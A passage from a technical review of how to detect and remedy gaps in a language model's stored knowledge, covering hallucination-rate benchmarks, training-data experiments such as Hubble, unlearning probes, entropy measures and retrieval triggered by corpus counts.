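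The rate can change a lot while knowledge changes little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest increase in accuracy. Most of that fall must have come from the model declining questions that its predecessor would have answered wrongly. These figures are not directly comparable with those for newer models, because the benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy.

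The hallucination rate therefore measures a model's tendency to guess. Accuracy is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge and treats recall failures and unnecessary abstentions as missing knowledge. Asking every model for its best guess on every question, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA, would remove most of the differences due to abstention.

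## How can a test for missing knowledge be checked and used?

To check a detector of missing knowledge, researchers need some facts that are certainly missing from a model's weights and others that are certainly stored there. A wrong answer doesn't show that a fact is missing, because the model may have stored it but failed to recall it. To obtain facts that the weights lack, researchers have invented facts, used events from after the training cutoff, left facts out of the training data, and tried to remove facts after training.

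### Facts a model cannot know

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Models that had never seen these facts scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about them. When the researchers added the facts to the pretraining text, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Invented facts are certainly absent from a model's training text until someone adds them, but a detector could recognise them by their odd names. Brzezinka's probes, for example, could tell invented athletes from obscure real ones. A test can avoid this problem by comparing invented facts that were added to the training text with others that were left out, since their names are equally odd.

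Questions about events after the training cutoff have a similar problem, because they often contain a recent date. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble*, a family of open models for studying memorisation. They took passages from Wikipedia articles about events after the cutoff of their main training text, then randomly chose which passages to add to that text. The included and omitted passages have similar dates, so a recent date doesn't reveal whether a passage was in the training text.

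*Hubble* is also the most thorough example of withholding facts from training. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on the same web text, but added material such as biographies and test questions for one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This design gives much better evidence than counting documents in existing training text, but it requires pretraining a model twice. The largest run used 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

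Fine-tuning takes less compute and can also control which facts a model has seen. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on questions about invented people, including their addresses and housemates, and held back other biographies. After training, the model answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. A classifier then used the model's activations at the end of each new question to predict whether the question concerned people from the training set, people outside it or both.

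The classifier was right 67% to 69% of the time, depending on the version. One version was right on 81% of yes-or-no questions, which state the detail being tested, but on only 47% of questions where the model had to supply the detail. Always choosing "in the training set" would have been right on 39% of the questions where the model supplied the detail. The activations therefore revealed little about exposure in this format, which is the closest to ordinary use. A better probe might find more, since Suslov read only the final layer, and Ferrando and colleagues found their most general familiarity features in middle layers.

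Researchers can also try to remove facts from a trained model, which they call unlearning. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) did this by further training a model to increase its error on the answers to easy science questions. They trained probes on the altered model and used them to predict the original model's errors on hard questions. For comparison, they trained other probes while randomly switching off parts of the model's attention layers, a method called dropout.

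The dropout probes gave the most accurate probabilities in eight of 12 comparisons and tied with the unlearning probes in a ninth, although dropout targets no particular fact. The unlearning probes were best in two, and ordinary probes, trained on the unaltered model, in one. Unlearning raised the AUROC above that of the ordinary probes in only four cases. The benefit seems to come mainly from making the model less certain, not from removing particular facts. Hager and colleagues describe their unlearning as a perturbation of the model's confidence, not an irreversible deletion. A fact that the altered model no longer produces may still be recoverable, so researchers shouldn't label it absent without checking, for example by measuring how quickly the model relearns it.

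Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from learning facts about named entities by pretraining them on text in which a program had replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. These models answered at most 3.9% of closed-book questions correctly, compared with 11% to 40% for models trained on the original text.

This is weaker evidence that the models lack these facts than it seems, because Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in test questions. A model that had stored a fact about a person would still fail a question about PERSON184, since that label doesn't identify anyone. The program also missed 10% to 13% of the names in the training text. Even if the models lack nearly all such facts, testing a detector also requires facts they have, for comparison.

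### Changing the evidence

Another way to check a score is to change the available evidence and see whether the score changes. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 400 questions from SQuAD with all of the accompanying passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or none of it. The model answered each question ten times at each level. Van Buuren then compared the entropy of the answers with a simpler measure of confidence, the share of answers that matched the most common one.

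These measures can differ even though they use the same ten answers. If five answers agree, confidence is 50% whether the other five are identical or all different, but entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 1.50 nats in the second.

Entropy rose as the passage got shorter, while confidence fell too slowly to match the drop in accuracy. On 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% but confidence was still 52%. Van Buuren had chosen these questions partly because their entropy was high without the passage, so the comparison on them favours entropy. Across all 400 questions, entropy had a modest advantage. With half the passage, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence.

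Removing a passage leaves the knowledge in the model's weights unchanged, so a pure measure of missing parametric knowledge should give a question the same score at all five levels. The model answered "Denver Broncos" every time, with or without the passage, when asked which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. Without the passage, it gave a stable correct answer on 54 of the 400 questions and consistently gave the same wrong answer on another 41. For example, it said "AFC" stood for "Asian Football Confederation" instead of "American Football Conference". Both are real organisations, so the question was ambiguous without the passage.

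A more direct test is to change the training text. In *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) did this with small models trained to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* or *Emma*. Wang trained an extra output to estimate how often the preceding eight characters had occurred in the training text. On new text from *Moby-Dick*, this estimate detected strings absent from the training text with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the entropy of the model's predictions.

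Wang then added eight more copies of 150 training passages and retrained the model. For strings that had previously occurred once, the correct value rose by 0.82 on a logarithmic scale. The model's estimate rose by only 0.002 for strings whose counts it had not been trained on, and by 0.016 for strings whose counts it had been trained on. It had apparently learned what common strings look like rather than how often each one occurred in its training data. On random strings, whose appearance gives no clue to their frequency, it detected unseen ones no better than chance. A detector for factual questions could make the same mistake by recognising the kinds of fact that are usually rare.

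### A worked protocol

*Hubble*'s models and training text are public, so researchers could use them to test a detector against both exposure and storage. A suitable choice is the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of text that included paraphrased biographies. The matching standard model, trained without those biographies, would serve as a control.

1. **Choose matched facts.** Take equal numbers of people whose biographies appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 times, and ask which university each attended. Nationality would be a poor choice, because Wei and colleagues chose names to suit it and a model could guess. Search the training text for each name together with its answer to confirm the count.
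2. **Test encoding.** Give both models each biography up to the name of the university and have them complete it eight times. Count the fact as stored if the trained model is right more than half the time. The twin's success rate shows how often a model can guess from the rest of the biography.
3. **Sample answers.** Ask for the university using only the person's name, once with greedy decoding and 20 times at a temperature of 1. Record whether the greedy answer is right and how much the samples vary.
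4. **Paraphrase.** Repeat the question in five wordings and note where a new wording turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.
5. **Compare the detector's scores.** Sort the answers into the four groups below and calculate the detector's average score in each group, separately for each exposure count.

| Group | A detector of missing knowledge | A detector of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
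| Stored, answered correctly | Low | Low |
| Stored, answered wrongly | Low | High |
| Not stored, answered wrongly | High | High |
| Not stored, answered correctly by chance | High | Low |

The groups should include many recall failures. Wei and colleagues found that after training on 16 exact copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could recover the remaining details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name.

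The most informative result would be the AUROC for separating stored facts from missing ones among only the wrong answers. It should be well above 0.5, the value expected of a detector that only picks up errors. The detector's scores should also stay the same when rephrasing the question turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The twin provides a further check. Suppose that for facts with 64 copies the detector's average score is 0.2 in the trained model and 0.8 in the twin, and that for facts with no copies it is 0.8 in both. The questions are identical, so the difference of 0.6 must come from what training changed in the model. A detector that recognises difficult questions would give both models similar scores. (Researchers would need to fit a probe separately to each model, using other facts, because the same activations can mean different things in different models.)

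This pattern could still come from entity familiarity, since the trained model has seen the names as well as the facts. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one detail in a biography but not another, so researchers could compare stored and missing details about the same person. Because some details are harder to learn than others, a stricter version would train a new model on biographies with one detail left out at random. If the detector gave the omitted details higher scores even for people whose names appeared 256 times, that would be strong evidence that it measures missing knowledge.

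For models without such random insertions, researchers would have to sort real facts by how often they appear in a corpus. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from models' answers by hand. They found that 24% were correct when the two things named never occurred together in a reference corpus, compared with 81% when they occurred together at least 20 times. Counts are informative, but a count of zero does not prove that a model lacks the fact. The protocol would still need the encoding test, and any comparison would be weaker because common and rare facts differ in many ways besides frequency.

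### Matching the remedy to the cause

A correct diagnosis is useful because each cause of failure needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model cannot complete a passage that contains the fact | Retrieve a document or add training text |
| Recall failure | The model completes the passage but fails the question | Let the model reason before answering |
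| Input ambiguity | The answers agree once the question specifies a reading | Ask the user to clarify |

A deployed system cannot run the passage test on a new question, because the test requires a passage that already contains the answer. Developers can instead use the test to label questions in advance and train a detector on the labels.

Adding a missing fact to the training text once is unlikely to be enough for a model to learn it. In *Hubble*, material that appeared only in the first quarter of training left little trace in the finished model, while material from the last quarter was easier to extract than the same material spread throughout. The same number of copies also had less effect when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Developers should therefore repeat new facts, preferably in varied wording and late in training.

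Reasoning is more useful for recall failures, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that it corrected many of them in tests. Training can also help. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and gave each sentence a small reward or penalty based on how often the things it named appeared together in Wikipedia. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on five sets of closed-book questions rose from 30% to 38%. The model did not need Wikipedia after training.

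### Retrieving only when evidence is thin

Some systems retrieve documents only when they detect a likely gap in the model's knowledge. Many rely on the model's own token probabilities, so they miss errors the model makes confidently. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use counts from the training text instead. They tested this mainly on OLMo-2, whose training corpus of about four trillion tokens can be searched in milliseconds.

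Their system makes two checks. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the corpus and retrieves documents if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, it extracts the pairs of things that the sentence connects, such as a film and its director. If a pair never occurs together within 1,000 tokens in the corpus, the system retrieves documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

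The table shows results for OLMo-2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Method | Average retrievals per question | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 20.1% |
| One retrieval for every question | 1.00 | 23.7% |
| Check of names in the question only | 0.76 | 27.6% |
| Check of generated sentences only | 1.82 | 30.2% |
| Both checks | 2.61 | 32.7% |

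Checking the names alone gave better results than always retrieving once, and required fewer retrievals. For names that occurred at most ten times, the full system scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model without documents. Two systems that relied on the model's own signals retrieved some documents but barely improved on the model without them.

However, most of the benefit comes from checking generated sentences, which does not isolate missing knowledge. In one example, a model confidently named Mario Camerini as the director of a film he did not direct. The system caught the error because the film and Camerini never occurred together in the corpus. It would have caught the error even if the weights contained the right director and the model had failed to recall him. The check also misses false statements about things that do occur together, and it can raise false alarms when the corpus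 uses another name, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

Results from Min and colleagues suggest that unnecessary retrieval can reduce accuracy, although they argue that it only adds a little time. On 2WikiMultihopQA, retrieving once for every question cut Llama 3 8B's score from 29.5% to 12.9%, presumably because poor documents misled the model. With both checks, the score rose to 38.4%. Using OLMo-2's corpus in place of GPT-5-chat's undisclosed training text raised the model's score from 50.1% to 59.7%.

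### Uncertainty after retrieval

Once the prompt includes documents, an uncertainty score can no longer serve as a simple measure of a gap in the weights. It may not reliably predict errors either. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five rules, which they call axioms, for how a score should change when a system adds a trustworthy document. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.)

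| Model's answer | What the document supports | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | The answer | Fall |
| Stays the same | A different answer | Rise |
| Changes | The new answer, not the old one | Fall |
| Changes | The old answer, not the new one | Rise |
| Stays the same | Neither, because it is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

They tested semantic entropy and six other measures on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, and no measure satisfied all five rules. The scores generally fell when they should have, but also tended to fall when they should have risen. On PopQA, for instance, Llama's average semantic entropy dropped from 4.10 to 3.38 when the model kept an answer that the retrieved document contradicted.

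Even irrelevant documents can make a model look more certain. Mistral's average semantic entropy on PopQA fell from 5.66 without a document to 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with a relevant one, so the irrelevant document lowered entropy about four-fifths as much as the relevant one. Longer passages also reduced entropy in van Buuren's experiment, but part of that reduction might come from having more text in the prompt, whether or not it helps. Replacing the removed text with irrelevant text of the same length would test this.

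Soudani and colleagues improved the scores by adjusting them for whether the answer changed and how well the document supported it. When they used a separate fact-checking model to measure support, the AUROC of Llama's semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The improvement comes largely from checking the answer against the document, so it is little evidence of what the weights contain. A system should therefore test for a knowledge gap before it adds documents, then check whether the documents support the answer.

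If they don't, and the system can't retrieve more information or get clarification, it should abstain. Abstaining may be easier for models that rely less on stored facts. When Cohen and colleagues supplied retrieved Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, their model trained without names declined 19% of the questions and scored 44.9, while its ordinary counterpart declined 11% and scored 35.7.
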